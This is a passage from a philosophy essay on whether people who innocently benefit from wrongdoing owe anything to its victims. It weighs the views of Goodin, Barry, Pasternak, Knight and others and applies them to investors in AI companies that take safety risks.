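The last variation reverses the numbers. Ten people got in through bribes, and Harvard turned away only one applicant, who would have got in if any one of the ten had not. Goodin and Barry think all ten should give up their gains, though there is only one person to compensate. In a note, they add that this would be true even if the bribes had displaced nobody and the class had simply been ten students larger. Suppose each place was worth $100,000 to the graduate who got it, and losing a place cost the rejected applicant $300,000:

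| | Total gain | Total loss | Due under a duty to compensate | Due under a duty to give up the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bribe, one applicant displaced | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ten bribes, one applicant displaced | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ten bribes, nobody displaced | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

If the ten graduates only had to compensate the one victim, each could pay $30,000 and keep $70,000. A single beneficiary would have had to give up all $100,000. Goodin and Barry object that doing wrong, or benefiting from it, should not become cheaper because more people share the cost. Otherwise, they say, parents would have a reason to recruit other parents. This is convincing for the parents, but their children are not paying a penalty. It is not obviously wrong for ten innocent people to split a cost that one of them would otherwise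 have had to meet alone. Goodin and Barry themselves say "presumably" when they extend the point to innocent beneficiaries.

In the second row, $700,000 remains after the victim has been fully compensated. He shouldn't get it, because he lost only one place and would then be profiting from the injustice done to him. Goodin and Barry suggest saving the surplus for years when victims outnumber beneficiaries, or spending it on measures against bribery in the admissions office. For an AI investor, the natural counterpart would be to pay for safety work. But in their example the victim is paid in full before any money goes to prevention, so an investor couldn't use it to justify funding safety research while people the company had harmed were still waiting for compensation.

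### Gains that don't count and losses the gain can't cover

Goodin and Barry don't think that people must give up everything they would have lacked without a wrong. If an attacker crashes a plane into an office tower, you might shelter from the smoke in a nearby bar and meet a stranger who later becomes your business partner and helps you make a fortune. You would never have met without the attack, but the fortune is only incidental to it, because nothing the attacker took from the victims has passed to you. The graduate's gains, however, are essential to the bribe. They include her education and everything she needed it to get, such as a higher income, social status, useful contacts and "perhaps even a spouse".

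The spouse is a strange item on the list, because the man on the waiting list lost a place at Harvard, which passed to her, but he did not lose her husband. She met her husband by being in a certain library at a certain time, much as you met your business partner by being in a certain bar. The test is even harder to apply when the bribes displaced nobody, because no applicant lost anything that could have passed to the ten graduates. Goodin and Barry still want the graduates to give up their gains. They could reply that the bribes wronged Harvard, which gave away ten places that it would otherwise have kept. They could also drop the test and count a gain as essential whenever the wrong was bound to produce it.

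The choice would affect investors. When a company skips safety work, the money it saves passes to them, but the safety that the public loses does not.

Sometimes the essential gain is much smaller than the loss. In another version of the story, the graduate was poorly suited to Harvard, struggled there and was too timid to use its opportunities. Say she gained $5,000, while the man on the waiting list lost $300,000. Goodin and Barry apply the same cap as Butt, so she owes $5,000. If she had hated Harvard and gained nothing from it, she would owe nothing, though the man's claim to compensation would be just as strong.

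That leaves $295,000. Her father should pay it if he can, and after him anyone who helped with the bribe. If none of them can, the man might have to bear part of the loss, for instance if he could easily have done almost as well at Swarthmore, another very good college, but never bothered to apply. Goodin and Barry suggest that the public could cover the rest. Spread over a million taxpayers, $295,000 comes to about 30 cents each. Nobody knows in advance whether they will be a victim of wrongdoing, so it would be rational to accept a greater chance of paying 30 cents in return for protection against losing $300,000. Many countries already compensate victims of crime this way. Goodin and Barry know of only one, New Zealand, that does the same for victims of accidents, and they take this as evidence that people care more about repairing losses when a wrong has caused them.

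### When the holder is not sure

The father's papers might contain only hints of a bribe, with no canceled check. Suppose the graduate thinks there is a 30% chance that he paid one, and her education has been worth $100,000 to her. Goodin and Barry suggest that she could give up $30,000. In a note, they mention a rival principle, that people in doubt should err on the side of justice. On that principle, she should give up the whole $100,000.

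Imagine ten graduates with the same evidence and the same $100,000 gain. On average, three of them got in through bribes. Under the weighted rule, each gives up $30,000, for a total of $300,000, which is what the three gained from the bribes. But each of the three keeps $70,000 that she shouldn't have, and each of the other seven loses $30,000 that is rightfully hers. If all ten give up the full gain, as the principle requires, no one keeps money gained through a bribe, but the seven lose $700,000. It is doubtful that this errs on the side of justice, because it is also unjust for someone who got in on merit to lose $100,000. If the chance of a bribe were only 1%, the principle would still require the full $100,000, whereas the weighted rule would require $1,000.

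Goodin and Barry leave room for other solutions. They insist only that someone with reason to suspect a wrong should ordinarily give up some of the gain. She should also take all reasonable steps to find out whether the wrong occurred, so she can't keep the probability low by leaving her father's boxes unopened.

The graduate is unsure about a fact but sure that a bribe would be wrong. Many investors may instead know roughly what an AI company does but be unsure whether exposing the public to that much danger is wrong. Goodin and Barry did not design their rule for this kind of doubt, and it isn't obvious that someone who is 30% confident in a moral judgment should pay 30% of what she would owe if it were true.

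### Reasons for paying less

By fifty, the graduate has also spent thirty years working hard. People generally deserve to keep what they earn by their own efforts, but her efforts built on the education, and it may be impossible to say how much of her success came from each. If she can't give up the tainted part without losing some of what is rightfully hers, two good principles conflict. Goodin and Barry don't say which should prevail, but they expect that sometimes she should be allowed to keep both parts.

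Giving something up can also be disruptive. Someone who buys a stolen car in good faith may arrange her job and her family's routine around it, and she could then lose more by returning it than she gained from having it. Partly for this reason, some legal systems let such buyers keep what they bought.

Barry and Wiens adapt the driveway example to cover people who spend money because they think a gain is theirs. You have saved $2,000 to repave your driveway when an enemy tricks a contractor, whom your neighbor has already paid, into paving it. A note tells you that the work is a gift from a friend, so you spend your savings on a long-overdue vacation. When your neighbor turns up, you no longer have the $2,000 and couldn't raise it without great hardship. Barry and Wiens suggest that you might owe whatever you would have spent on a vacation if you had already paid $2,000 for the driveway.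 If you would have taken a $700 trip, you would owe your neighbor $700. But people who suspected that something was wrong with the gift and made their plans anyway can't use having spent the money as an excuse.

Goodin and Barry call such considerations "pleas in mitigation". The graduate starts out owing the whole gain and must show why she should pay less. They admit that such pleas may be common and strong, in which case many beneficiaries would owe far less than the basic rule suggests. In the Harvard case the pleas are fairly weak, because the graduate would lose only money, not her diploma. They are weaker still for an investor who holds listed shares, since she can quickly sell some without disturbing the rest of her life. An investor who sold last year and put the money into a house has a better excuse, at least if she had no reason to doubt her claim to the gain when she bought the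 house.

### When no victim needs the money

Suppose Bill steals John's car, sells it and gives the money to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft. John then gets full compensation from Bill. Barry and Wiens think that Susan now owes John nothing, and conjecture that such cases undermine the idea of a general duty to give up innocent gains. Barry also co-wrote the article on the Harvard bribe, so at least one of the view's defenders seems less than certain of it.

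Parr reaches the opposite verdict on a very similar case. An embezzler moves a victim's money into an unsuspecting woman's account and later repays the victim in full. Parr thinks the woman still has a special reason to give up her gain. Readers may well disagree about this, but both cases are poor tests. Once the thief has repaid what he took, the money he gave away is in effect his own, and the recipient has a present from a thief. The case of the ten graduates whose bribes displaced nobody is a better test, because their fathers have not repaid anything.

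Undeserved luck can't be Goodin and Barry's reason for requiring those ten to give up their gains. The ten did nothing to earn the money and can't explain why they should have it when others don't, but the same is true of students and their places when Harvard admits them through a clerical error. If such an error left nobody worse off, Goodin and Barry would not ask the students to give up anything. If undeserved luck were the reason, the duty would belong to distributive justice, which is where *On corrective and distributive requirements* puts it.

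A more promising answer is that parents who bribe officials to help their children would have less reason to do so if the children couldn't keep the gains. The same reasoning applies to managers who risk other people's safety to raise the share price. But the threat of losing the gains deters only people who think it might be carried out, so it would do little to stop a father who expects his bribe never to be discovered. Parr adds that there would still seem to be something wrong with keeping such a gain even if nobody could be deterred.

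Goodin holds that a past wrong taints the title to whatever came from it. Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, asks what this could mean. If the taint is something like a contagion that makes it bad to hold the money, passing the money on would only spread it, and the ten should burn their gains. If the taint means that their claim to the money is weaker than a claim to honest earnings, we still need an explanation of why it is weaker.

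Goodin and Barry partly answer the worry about contagion. They consider whether people who benefit from an anti-bribery program funded by the surplus would themselves be benefiting from the original wrong. They say that perhaps these people would, but not at the victim's expense, so the money doesn't wrongly enrich them. But the ten graduates can also say that they did not gain at any applicant's expense, since nobody lost a place because of them.

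The view is therefore much easier to defend when a victim exists but can't be found than when nobody has lost anything. The graduate whose list burned can't say that the fire made the money hers, because one of those 1,000 people has a better claim to it. When nobody has a better claim, the best reason for making her give up the gain is probably that it would discourage future wrongs. That reason justifies a rule that a government or a university might adopt, but it's less clear that it gives her a duty when no such rule exists. Even Parr, who believes in the duty, makes an exception where the only way to avoid benefiting would be to destroy the goods. That exception rarely helps people whose gain is in money, because someone else can nearly always use it.

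### Intended and accidental beneficiaries

One graduate got into Harvard because her father bribed the official for her sake. Another got in because a stranger with a grudge bribed the official to keep a certain candidate out, and she happened to be next on the list. Goodin and Barry hold that the two owe exactly the same, their whole gain and nothing beyond it. The father's guilt doesn't pass to his daughter because he was thinking of her when he paid. (In a note they are less firm, and allow that being the intended beneficiary may make some difference, though it can't make all the difference.)

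Parr disagrees. Suppose Anna was born with two eyes and Ben with none. Carl was born with one eye, and his parents stole a second for him from an unknown victim. Dora was born with none. Surgeons can painlessly move an eye either from Anna to Ben or from Carl to Dora, but not both. Parr thinks they should move Carl's, because the thieves intended him to have a second eye. Where a wrongdoer did not intend the gain, Parr would treat it like any other piece of luck. The stranger's grudge would then give the second graduate no special reason to pay, whereas Goodin and Barry would ask her for everything she gained.

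Lindstad doubts that the example of the eyes shows much. If Anna and Carl have both grown up with two eyes and are equally attached to them, the difference between the two cases seems to shrink. Lindstad also points out that wanting to give a child a second eye is a good intention, and that the immoral part of the plan was the theft. Suppose Carl's mother had stolen the eye for no particular reason, and decided to give it to him only when he was born with one eye. On Parr's view, there would be less reason to take it from him, which is hard to believe.

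These replies support Goodin and Barry's claim that the wrongdoer's intentions don't matter. But they also raise a problem for the rest of Goodin and Barry's view. If Carl's claim to his second eye is as good as Anna's, the theft has not weakened it at all. Goodin and Barry could answer that an eye is the clearest example of something a person has built a life around, so Carl has an overwhelming plea in mitigation that he wouldn't have if his parents had stolen money for him.

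Butt thinks the duty weighs most on people the wrongdoer meant to benefit, such as a company's shareholders. Goodin and Barry would ask no more of them than of accidental beneficiaries. Goodin and Pasternak are stricter about what the shareholders themselves intend. They think someone who intends in certain ways to benefit from a wrong, and acts on that intention, does something wrong even if she couldn't have avoided the gain.

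## The view that benefiting matters only when one seeks the gain or sustains the harm

Butt, Goodin and Barry start from the fact that someone has gained from a wrong. Barry and Wiens think that this fact alone never creates a duty to the victim, and that it matters whether keeping the gain sustains the harm. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak thinks it also matters whether the beneficiary chose or intended the gain.

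AI investors choose their gains, so Pasternak's approach is likely to be harder on them than one that treats all beneficiaries alike. Barry and Wiens's approach may be easier on them, because an investor who sells her shares does not obviously make anyone safer.

### When keeping a gain sustains a harm

Barry and Wiens begin with two cases that they think any theory must tell apart. In the first, Susan has the car that Bill stole from John, and she must return it. In the second, which is much like Goodin and Barry's plane crash, a man takes refuge in a café from a terrorist's bomb and meets his future business partner there. It seems far-fetched that the two owe the injured anything special.

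A third example is closer to how markets work. After the theft, John needs a car, reads the used-car ads and buys one from Susan, who this time has received nothing from Bill. She has gained from the theft because it brought her a customer, but nobody would think she owes John part of the price.

One explanation is that beneficiaries owe something only when they hold the victim's property. Barry and Wiens think this is too narrow. Suppose the senior members of a law firm run it in a way that systematically holds women back. Nobody can say which women would have won promotion under a fair procedure, so none of the men has a job that belongs to a particular woman. Still, the men who rose through this system seem to owe their female colleagues something. Barry and Wiens therefore propose that an innocent beneficiary owes the victim a remedy if and only if the victim's claim is still unresolved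 and the beneficiary either:

- holds a thing, or an amount of value, to which the victim has a claim; or
- has gained through an advantage that a practice or institution gave her in violation of the victim's claims on it.

A person owes something extra for an advantage only if it brought her a material benefit. If a university discriminates against women, every man who applies has a better chance of getting in. But the men it rejects anyway owe the women no more than other men do, while the men it admits owe them something extra.

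A man at the law firm can't escape the duty by showing that he would have won his promotion anyway. Barry and Wiens compare him with a company that gets a government contract because a third party bribed the officials. Even if the company would have won without the bribe, it must at least accept a new round of bidding. Butt's view, by contrast, caps the duty at what the wrong added. An AI company might have become just as valuable if it had been more careful. On Butt's view, its shareholders would then owe nothing for its carelessness, but on Barry and Wiens's view they might still have a duty.

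What the duty requires depends on the wrong. The promoted men might have to compete for their jobs again under fair rules. But if the firm had paid to train only men, a fair competition would probably select the same men, and the women would need some other remedy.

### When giving up the gain would not help

The duty ends once somebody has resolved the victim's claim. Suppose the women sue the law firm, which compensates them fully and reforms its practices. The men still have jobs they got through discrimination, but Barry and Wiens think they no longer owe the women anything. Similarly, if the government compensates John for his car, Susan owes him nothing, though she may owe the government, which paid for his loss. Good luck doesn't resolve a claim. If losing the car led John to a chance meeting that changed his life for the better, Susan would still have to return the car.

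Barry and Wiens ask only what beneficiaries owe to victims. They leave aside what happens when the victim has died, and whether someone might have to give up a gain that no victim will receive. On their view, the ten Harvard graduates whose bribes displaced nobody would owe nothing to any applicant.

The hardest case for Barry and Wiens's theory is one where the victims still have a claim but giving up the benefit would not help them. Suppose a man at the law firm learns about the discrimination just as the firm offers him a promotion. He is confident that if he refuses, another man will get the job in the same unfair way. Barry and Wiens think he should refuse anyway, even if he gets a reputation as a troublemaker and finds it much harder to advance. If he accepts, he must make greater sacrifices for the women than he would otherwise have to.

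This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why beneficiaries owe anything. They say that someone who keeps a benefit contributes to the persistence of the harm, and that we have fairly strict duties not to contribute to harm. But the women are no better off if a different man takes the job. Barry and Wiens could reply that people can contribute to a harm that would have happened without them. If two men push a car off a cliff when one could have done it alone, both have contributed. But the man at the law firm does nothing comparable to pushing the car. If he does wrong by accepting, it seems to be because he knowingly profits from an injustice to his colleagues, which is very close to the idea Barry and Wiens wanted to replace.

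Their criterion also depends heavily on which claims people have. In one example, Wanda and Brent are the only candidates for a job. Hank steals Wanda's car, she misses the interview, and Brent gets the job. Wanda had no right to the job, and the employer treated both candidates fairly, so Brent seems to owe her nothing. But many people think he does owe her something if Hank stole the car to help him. Barry and Wiens respond by supposing that everyone has a claim that others not obstruct their participation in a fair hiring process. If so, Brent holds his job in violation of Wanda's claim, whatever Hank intended, and should at least offer to be interviewed again.

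Once we can add claims like this one, the criterion can be made to fit almost any verdict. Barry and Wiens accept that the criterion won't settle disputes about which claims people have. Suppose one company buys a competitor and shuts it down to increase its market share, but a third company picks up the customers instead. They think we can't say whether the third company owes anything to consumers or to the workers who lost their jobs until we know whether those people had a claim against the takeover.

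Barry and Wiens, like Goodin and Barry, don't think being the intended beneficiary of a wrong adds anything to what a person owes. In 1993 a German nationalist stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles so that Steffi Graf, who was German, could regain the top ranking. Barry and Wiens find it implausible that his intention gave Graf a different kind of duty from that of the other players who benefited from Seles's absence, although she might owe more if she gained more.

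### Gains that people choose

The Harvard graduate, the homeowner with the new driveway and the islander with the extra roots had no chance to refuse their benefits. In a 2014 article, "Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing", Pasternak considered people who could have refused. The article's central example, as Unterreiner describes it in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, is a company that knowingly contracts with an overseas factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. The contract lowers the company's costs and raises its profits.

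Suppose the company gains $1 million from the contract. The workers are due $3 million in compensation, and the factory can pay only $1.5 million. Under the net-benefit cap, the company would pay $1 million and the workers would still be $500,000 short. Pasternak thinks it is reasonable to make the company pay more than it gained, so it might have to cover the whole $1.5 million shortfall. On this view, we have a duty to victims not to benefit from the wrong done to them. The company broke that duty when it accepted the benefit, so it is no longer one of the innocent people the cap is meant to protect.

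The verdict is convincing, but the company may owe the extra $500,000 because its payments help keep the factory in business. A cleaner test would be someone who buys a batch of the factory's shirts from a charity shop years after the factory has closed. She knows how the workers were treated and is pleased with the price, but nothing she pays supports the abuse. It is much less clear that she owes the workers more than she saved. An investor who buys old shares from a departing engineer falls between these two cases, because the company gets none of her money but its work continues.

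Fullinwider's exception for knowing and willing beneficiaries is weaker than Pasternak's claim. Fullinwider suggested that such people bear some of the costs, which someone can do without paying more than she gained.

Unterreiner objects that a duty not to benefit from injustice would catch too many people. In the film *Thank You for Smoking*, a tobacco lobbyist accuses Goode, an anti-smoking campaigner, of wanting young cancer patients to die so that his budget will go up. Goode benefits from the tobacco industry's wrongs, and he could have avoided this by working for an insurance company. News organizations gain readers when they criticize an unjust president. It would be odd to make Goode or the news organizations give up their earnings, and even odder to penalize them as well.

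Unterreiner proposes that choosing a gain is wrong only if the person means to use the injustice to enrich himself. In a hypothetical variation on the film, a reporter finds a diary in which Goode celebrates a rise in teenage deaths because it will pay for spring break in Cancun. He has done the same work for the same salary as the sincere Goode of the film. Unterreiner thinks that the diarist owes something and the sincere Goode doesn't, but leaves open whether the diarist owes one cent or his whole salary.

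The diary shows that Goode is a worse man than he seemed. It is less clear why he would therefore owe the patients anything, since he has done them exactly as much good as the sincere Goode.

Pasternak returned to the subject in "Fair Play and Wrongful Benefits" (2017). Fair play is the principle that people who accept the benefits of a joint effort should bear a fair share of its burdens. If the residents of a street pay for a lamp, a neighbor who sits outside to read by it every evening should probably help pay. The principle suggests that someone who enjoys the gain from a wrong and leaves the victim with all the burdens is a kind of free rider. The comparison isn't exact, because the residents agreed to pay for the lamp and victims never agreed to anything. A standard objection to fair play is that people can't make others owe them something by forcing benefits on them. This objection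 could help a nurse whose pension fund buys AI shares without asking her, but not someone who chose to buy them.

### Intending a gain one cannot avoid

Pasternak and Goodin (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, argue that someone who can't avoid gaining from a wrong, and did nothing to bring it about, is still not innocent if she forms certain intentions to benefit from it and acts on them. They argue that both sides of the debate have made the natural assumption that anyone in her position is innocent.

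Intending to benefit is more than expecting to benefit or being glad about it. Pasternak and Goodin cite the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people who intend something have settled on a plan that shapes what they do next. Suppose two retired bus drivers receive pensions tied to the profits of a construction firm. The firm starts skipping safety inspections, which raises each pension by $200 a month, and the rules don't let either of them refuse the money. One is uneasy when she finds out, and puts the extra money aside. The other concludes that the inspections will probably never resume, and rents a bigger apartment that she can afford only if they don't.

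They receive the same amount and have equally little choice about it. But the second driver has made other people's danger part of her plans, and this seems to be the kind of conduct Pasternak and Goodin have in mind. She hasn't made the buildings less safe, but she has given herself a reason to hope that the firm won't change and to keep quiet if she could help to change it. And because she didn't sign her lease in good faith, it can't excuse her from giving up the money, as it otherwise might.

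It doesn't follow that she owes more than the other driver. A wrongful intention may deserve criticism without creating a debt, and the residents of those buildings have lost the same amount of safety whatever she does with her $200.

### What people think of those who bet on disaster

Psychologists have tested whether people blame someone for seeking to gain from a harm that he can't cause. Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012), in *Benefiting From Misfortune*, started with the case of Greg Lippmann, a Deutsche Bank trader who advised investors to bet on mortgage defaults before the American housing crisis. They thought the public disliked such bets because a person who makes one has a reason to root for other people's suffering, which they called a "wicked desire".

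They ran four online studies with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In most of the studies, participants read about a fund manager, Mr. Green, who bought "catastrophe bonds". For some participants the bonds paid off if a disaster struck a poor country, and for others if it didn't. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how wrong and blameworthy his action was. One study instead described a wealthy investor, Mr. Brown, who bet either that a company's share price would fall or that it would rise.

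| Participants | What the investor did | Average blame when the bet was on harm | Average blame when the bet was against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Bought earthquake bonds | 4.33 | 2.35 |
| 200 | Bet on a share price | 3.68 | 2.55 |
| 116 | Bought hurricane bonds for profit | 4.78 | 2.76 |
| (same study) | Bought hurricane bonds to offset other losses | 2.26 | 2.45 |
| 145 | Bought earthquake bonds | 4.58 | 3.26 |
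| (same study) | Sold them the next day | 3.35 | 3.08 |

The share-price study also varied the outcome, and participants blamed Mr. Brown for betting that the price would fall about as much when he lost millions as when he made millions. In the hurricane study, they thought Mr. Green wanted a hurricane much more when he would profit from one (7.35 out of 9) than when he would profit from its absence (1.20). When the bonds only offset losses that the hurricane would cause his firm, both this difference and the extra blame disappeared. Perceived desire statistically accounted for the pattern of blame. Participants did not seem to think that he could cause the hurricane.

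In the last study, Mr. Green sold his bonds a day after buying them because his firm needed cash. Participants thought worse of his character if he had bet on an earthquake, but didn't blame him significantly more for the sale. They objected to the purchase, which gave him a reason to want the earthquake.

The blame was fairly mild, with even the highest average slightly below the middle of the scale. Inbar and colleagues didn't ask whether the investors should give up their winnings or who should receive them. An earthquake is also a misfortune rather than a wrong, and every investor in the studies had chosen to bet. The results therefore can't show that a beneficiary owes anything. Asking people directly about duties wouldn't settle the matter either, because most people could be mistaken.

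The results are still useful, because philosophers in this debate rely heavily on reactions to examples. A reader who feels that someone who gained from a wrong ought to pay may be picturing a person who is glad that it happened. People blamed Mr. Brown as much for a losing bet as for a winning one, which suggests that they blamed him for seeking the gain and not for having it. This gives some support to Pasternak and Goodin's focus on intention. It doesn't count against Goodin and Barry, who never said that the Harvard graduate was to blame. The hurricane study also can't fully separate the desire from the gain, because the manager who was only offsetting losses would not have made an overall profit from a hurricane either.

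### Profiting from risks, and profiting because of them

Most AI investors are betting that share prices will rise. If a company's system caused a catastrophe, its shares would probably collapse, so its shareholders have good reason to hope that nothing goes wrong. Someone who bets against AI shares because she expects a disaster would be more like Mr. Green, even if she spends her days campaigning for safety.

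But shareholders can also gain from dangers that never turn into disasters. Suppose Ruth and Leo each buy $10,000 of shares in the same company. Ruth thinks it makes a good product. She knows it puts the public at risk, and she would be delighted if it earned the same money more safely. Leo buys because the company skips tests its rivals run. He expects this to get its products to market six months earlier, and he would sell if it started testing. The shares double, and each of them makes $10,000.

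Ruth and Leo both hoped to profit from a company that takes risks, but only Leo hoped to profit because it takes them. Leo doesn't want anyone to get hurt, unlike the Goode of the diary, who welcomed the deaths. He wants speed, and he would be happy to learn that the untested products were perfectly safe. But if it is wrong to release such products untested, his plan depends on the company's doing wrong. In an earlier version of the essay, Unterreiner contrasts using an injustice as a means to one's own benefit with benefiting as a side effect of pursuing something else, and Leo seems to be doing the first.

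Ruth is more like another of Unterreiner's characters, a director who made a patriotic film about hunting down terrorists. Shortly before its release, a real attack enrages the public, and the crowds that come to see the film make him rich. Unterreiner thinks the director can keep the money because he didn't aim to profit from the attack. Ruth didn't aim to profit from recklessness either, but she knew about the risks when she bought and could sell tomorrow, while the director could not have known about the attack when he made his film. On Pasternak's view, this is enough to make Ruth a voluntary beneficiary of any wrong the company commits, and she might then owe more than her gain.

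Many investors are less clear about their reasons than Ruth or Leo. An investor could ask herself how she would react if the company delayed a profitable product by six months for more testing. If she would be disappointed about the share price but glad about the testing, she is closer to Ruth. If she would write to the managers urging them to release the product now, she is closer to Leo. In writing to them, she would also be trying to bring about the wrong, which is contributing to it and not just benefiting from it.

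Other investors have never thought about the risks. Unlike Pasternak's company, they don't knowingly benefit from a wrong, but ignorance is a poor excuse when the facts are easy to find. Barry and Wiens make a similar point about shoppers, who can usually learn something about how their clothes were made.

### Whether holding a share keeps anyone in danger

When Ruth sells her shares, another investor buys them, the company continues the same work, and the public remains in the same danger. A small shareholder who keeps her shares therefore isn't sustaining the danger in the ordinary sense of the word. Susan's case is different, because John lacks his car for as long as she has it. A shareholder with enough votes to stop the dangerous work would also be different, but few investors in AI companies have nearly that much power.

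But Barry and Wiens's criterion doesn't require the beneficiary to make this kind of difference. They discuss shoppers in rich countries who buy cheap clothes made by textile workers on unacceptably low wages, often in dangerous conditions. Barry and Wiens think the shoppers owe the workers a remedy even if they don't know this and aren't to blame for not knowing. The workers have claims on how governments design and regulate the labor market, and the clothes are cheap because those claims go unmet. The shoppers sustain the harm unless they compensate the workers or press for reform.

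AI shareholders may be in a similar position. The public may have a claim to laws that stop companies from exposing it to serious danger without good reason. If it does, and weak laws let a company profit from such exposure, the company's shareholders benefit from the violation of that claim. They could owe something even before an accident happens, because Barry and Wiens count the violation of a right as a wrongful harm even when it leaves nobody worse off.

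Selling would not then discharge Ruth's duty, because she would still have her $10,000 and the public's claim would still be unresolved. Like the shoppers, she would have to help compensate the people exposed or press for reform. Compensation is hard to work out for people who have been endangered but not yet injured, so pressing for better laws or for changes at the company may be more practical. If the company reformed and fully compensated the people it had wronged, she could keep the money, just as the men at the law firm can keep their jobs after the women win their lawsuit.

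An investor who already thinks a company is wronging the public is in the same position as the man whose firm offers him an unfair promotion. If she doesn't buy the shares, someone else will, so her refusal won't make the public any safer. If Barry and Wiens are right about him, she should still refuse, and if she buys anyway, she will have to do more for the people in danger than an investor who learned of the wrong only after buying.

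## The view that benefiting alone creates no duty

Barry and Wiens still count benefit as part of what creates the duty, but other philosophers would leave it out. They can agree that the islander with the extra roots should feed her neighbor, but they deny that she owes this because she gained from a wrong. If they are right, a fortune made from reckless AI work creates only the duties that an equal fortune from soft drinks would.

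### Gains from a wrong and gains from a storm

On Butt's island, B did nothing to earn her extra 200 kilos of roots, and C wasn't responsible for losing hers. In *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, Knight (2013) argues that this is enough to explain why B should help. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through brute luck, the outcome of risks they didn't choose to take. B was lucky and C was not. A has even more roots than B, but got them by working all day. This explanation doesn't depend on D's crime, so it would be the same if a landslide had moved the river.

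Most examples in the debate are structured like the island case, so Knight thinks they support both views equally. To choose between the views, we need a case where someone else has gained just as much, but not from wrongdoing.

Suppose a town gives $9,000 every year to a resident whose name it draws at random. This year Tom's name comes up, but a man who hates him bribes an official to draw again, and Nina, who suspects nothing, gets the money. The same week, a storm uncovers an old gold coin in Omar's garden, and he sells it for $9,000. Tom, Nina and Omar were equally well off before. The briber and the official then die penniless, and the town has no money left to give Tom.

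| | After the bribe and the storm | If Nina pays Tom | If all three share the luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | $9,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Omar | $9,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Tom | $0 | $9,000 | $6,000 |

If Nina pays Tom, as Butt would ask, all three end up with what they would have had without the bribe. But Nina then has $9,000 less than Omar, though both got their money by luck and neither did anything wrong. Knight thinks this is unfair. He accepts that such an inequality can be justified, for instance if it helps the worst off, but he finds no justification here. A simple luck egalitarian would ask Nina and Omar to give Tom $3,000 each.

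Many readers will still think that Nina should pay more than Omar, because Tom won the draw. The luck view also, awkwardly, recommends the same final amounts whether or not anyone paid a bribe. Without the bribe, Tom and Omar would have had $9,000 each, and each would have owed Nina $3,000. Knight could reply that we can learn a lot about the briber from the bribe, but not how much three innocent people should have.

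Duus-Otterström describes a more general disagreement behind this one. Some philosophers think we should return stolen goods only if doing so brings us closer to a fair distribution. Others think the victim has a claim to have the theft put right whether or not that makes the distribution fairer. The second view seems right about Tom, but it doesn't refute the sceptic. If Tom has a claim to the $9,000 because he won it, that claim explains why Nina should hand it over, and her having benefited only identifies her as the person who has the money.

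Knight would question even Tom's claim. Todd Calder, who defends the beneficiary pays principle, gives the example of a child who hands his toy to a friend because he thinks it is hers. She must give it back. Knight adds another child, whose toy fell out of the sky, and asks why this child and the friend shouldn't share the burden of making up for the lost toy. One could reply that only the friend isn't entitled to her toy, but Knight writes that this "simply asserts what needs to be shown". His position is hard to accept in this case, because most people think the first child owns his toy, and not only because the law says so.

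### Victims and people who are merely unlucky

Knight's other test concerns who should receive the money. Two people each have $10,000 a year. One is the victim of an injustice, and the other was born with little talent for earning a living. A third person has innocently gained $10,000 a year from the injustice. Under the beneficiary pays principle, all of that gain would go to the victim, who would then have $20,000 a year while the person with little earning talent still had $10,000. Knight thinks it would be fairer for those two to have $15,000 each.

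Robert Huseby makes a similar objection in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), which rejects the principle altogether. Duus-Otterström quotes him as calling the causal link between beneficiary and victim a "quite superficial reason" to favor the victim. Huseby doesn't propose luck egalitarianism as a replacement, so his objection doesn't depend on it.

A defender of the principle could say that nobody should fall below a decent minimum, and that the principle applies only above it. Knight answers that the higher we set the minimum, the less difference the principle makes. Duus-Otterström claims only that there is some reason to favor the victim, and allows that this reason may be just strong enough to break ties.

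Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, reply to Knight and Huseby with the example of the law firm that holds women back. They think the men who were promoted owe something to their female colleagues. Luck egalitarianism can explain why the men should give something up, but it would let them give it all to other people who are badly off through no fault of their own, such as people who lost their homes in a flood, and nothing to the women.

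This is a good reply to the claim that luck explains everything we want to say about such cases. It does less to show that favoring the women is fair, which Knight and Huseby deny. It also doesn't help with Omar. Barry and Kirby mention the complaint that a beneficiary must pay while an equally lucky person need not, but the law firm example shows only who should receive the money, not why people who gained from a wrong should pay more than people who gained as much by chance.

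### How people divide the money

Knight relies on readers finding the unequal split unfair, but many people seem not to. Lindstad cites a 2017 study by Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry as a sign that people commonly think innocent beneficiaries have special responsibilities. The study consists of four experiments, each with about fifty Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk.

Participants read about Walter, who has received $10,000 because of an injustice he played no part in. The culprits have disappeared. John is the victim of that injustice, and Hugh has had very bad luck. Both earn just enough to meet their basic needs. Participants used sliders to divide the $10,000 among the three men. Later experiments made Hugh the victim of a different injustice, or added a third needy man and a stranger who had already compensated everyone in full.

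| Participants | What the story said | Average for the victim of Walter's injustice | Average for the victim of another injustice | Average for the unlucky man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | One victim, one unlucky man | $4,591 | | $2,384 |
| 48 | Victims of two separate injustices | $4,902 | $2,299 | |
| 42 | A stranger has fully compensated everyone | $3,155 | $1,533 | $1,486 |
| 47 | The same, and nobody minds any longer what happened | $3,038 | $1,643 | $1,174 |

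In the first experiment, 64% gave John more than Hugh, and 28% made Walter give something away without favoring John. The rest let Walter keep everything. In the second, 71% favored the victim of the injustice that had benefited Walter. Opinion was more divided once a stranger had compensated everyone. Half the participants in the third experiment still favored John, but only 32% did in the fourth.

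These results count against Knight's prediction about the split. They are weaker evidence on whether Walter owes anything, because the story said he already believed he should give some of the money away. It also didn't say where the money came from, so some participants may have assumed it was John's. The researchers reply that such participants would have returned all of it, and only three of the 47 people in the first experiment did. The study tests whether people favor the victim over someone who is merely unlucky. Most importantly for the sceptic, it doesn't test whether they would ask more of Nina than of Omar, because nobody in the story had gained $10,000 by chance.

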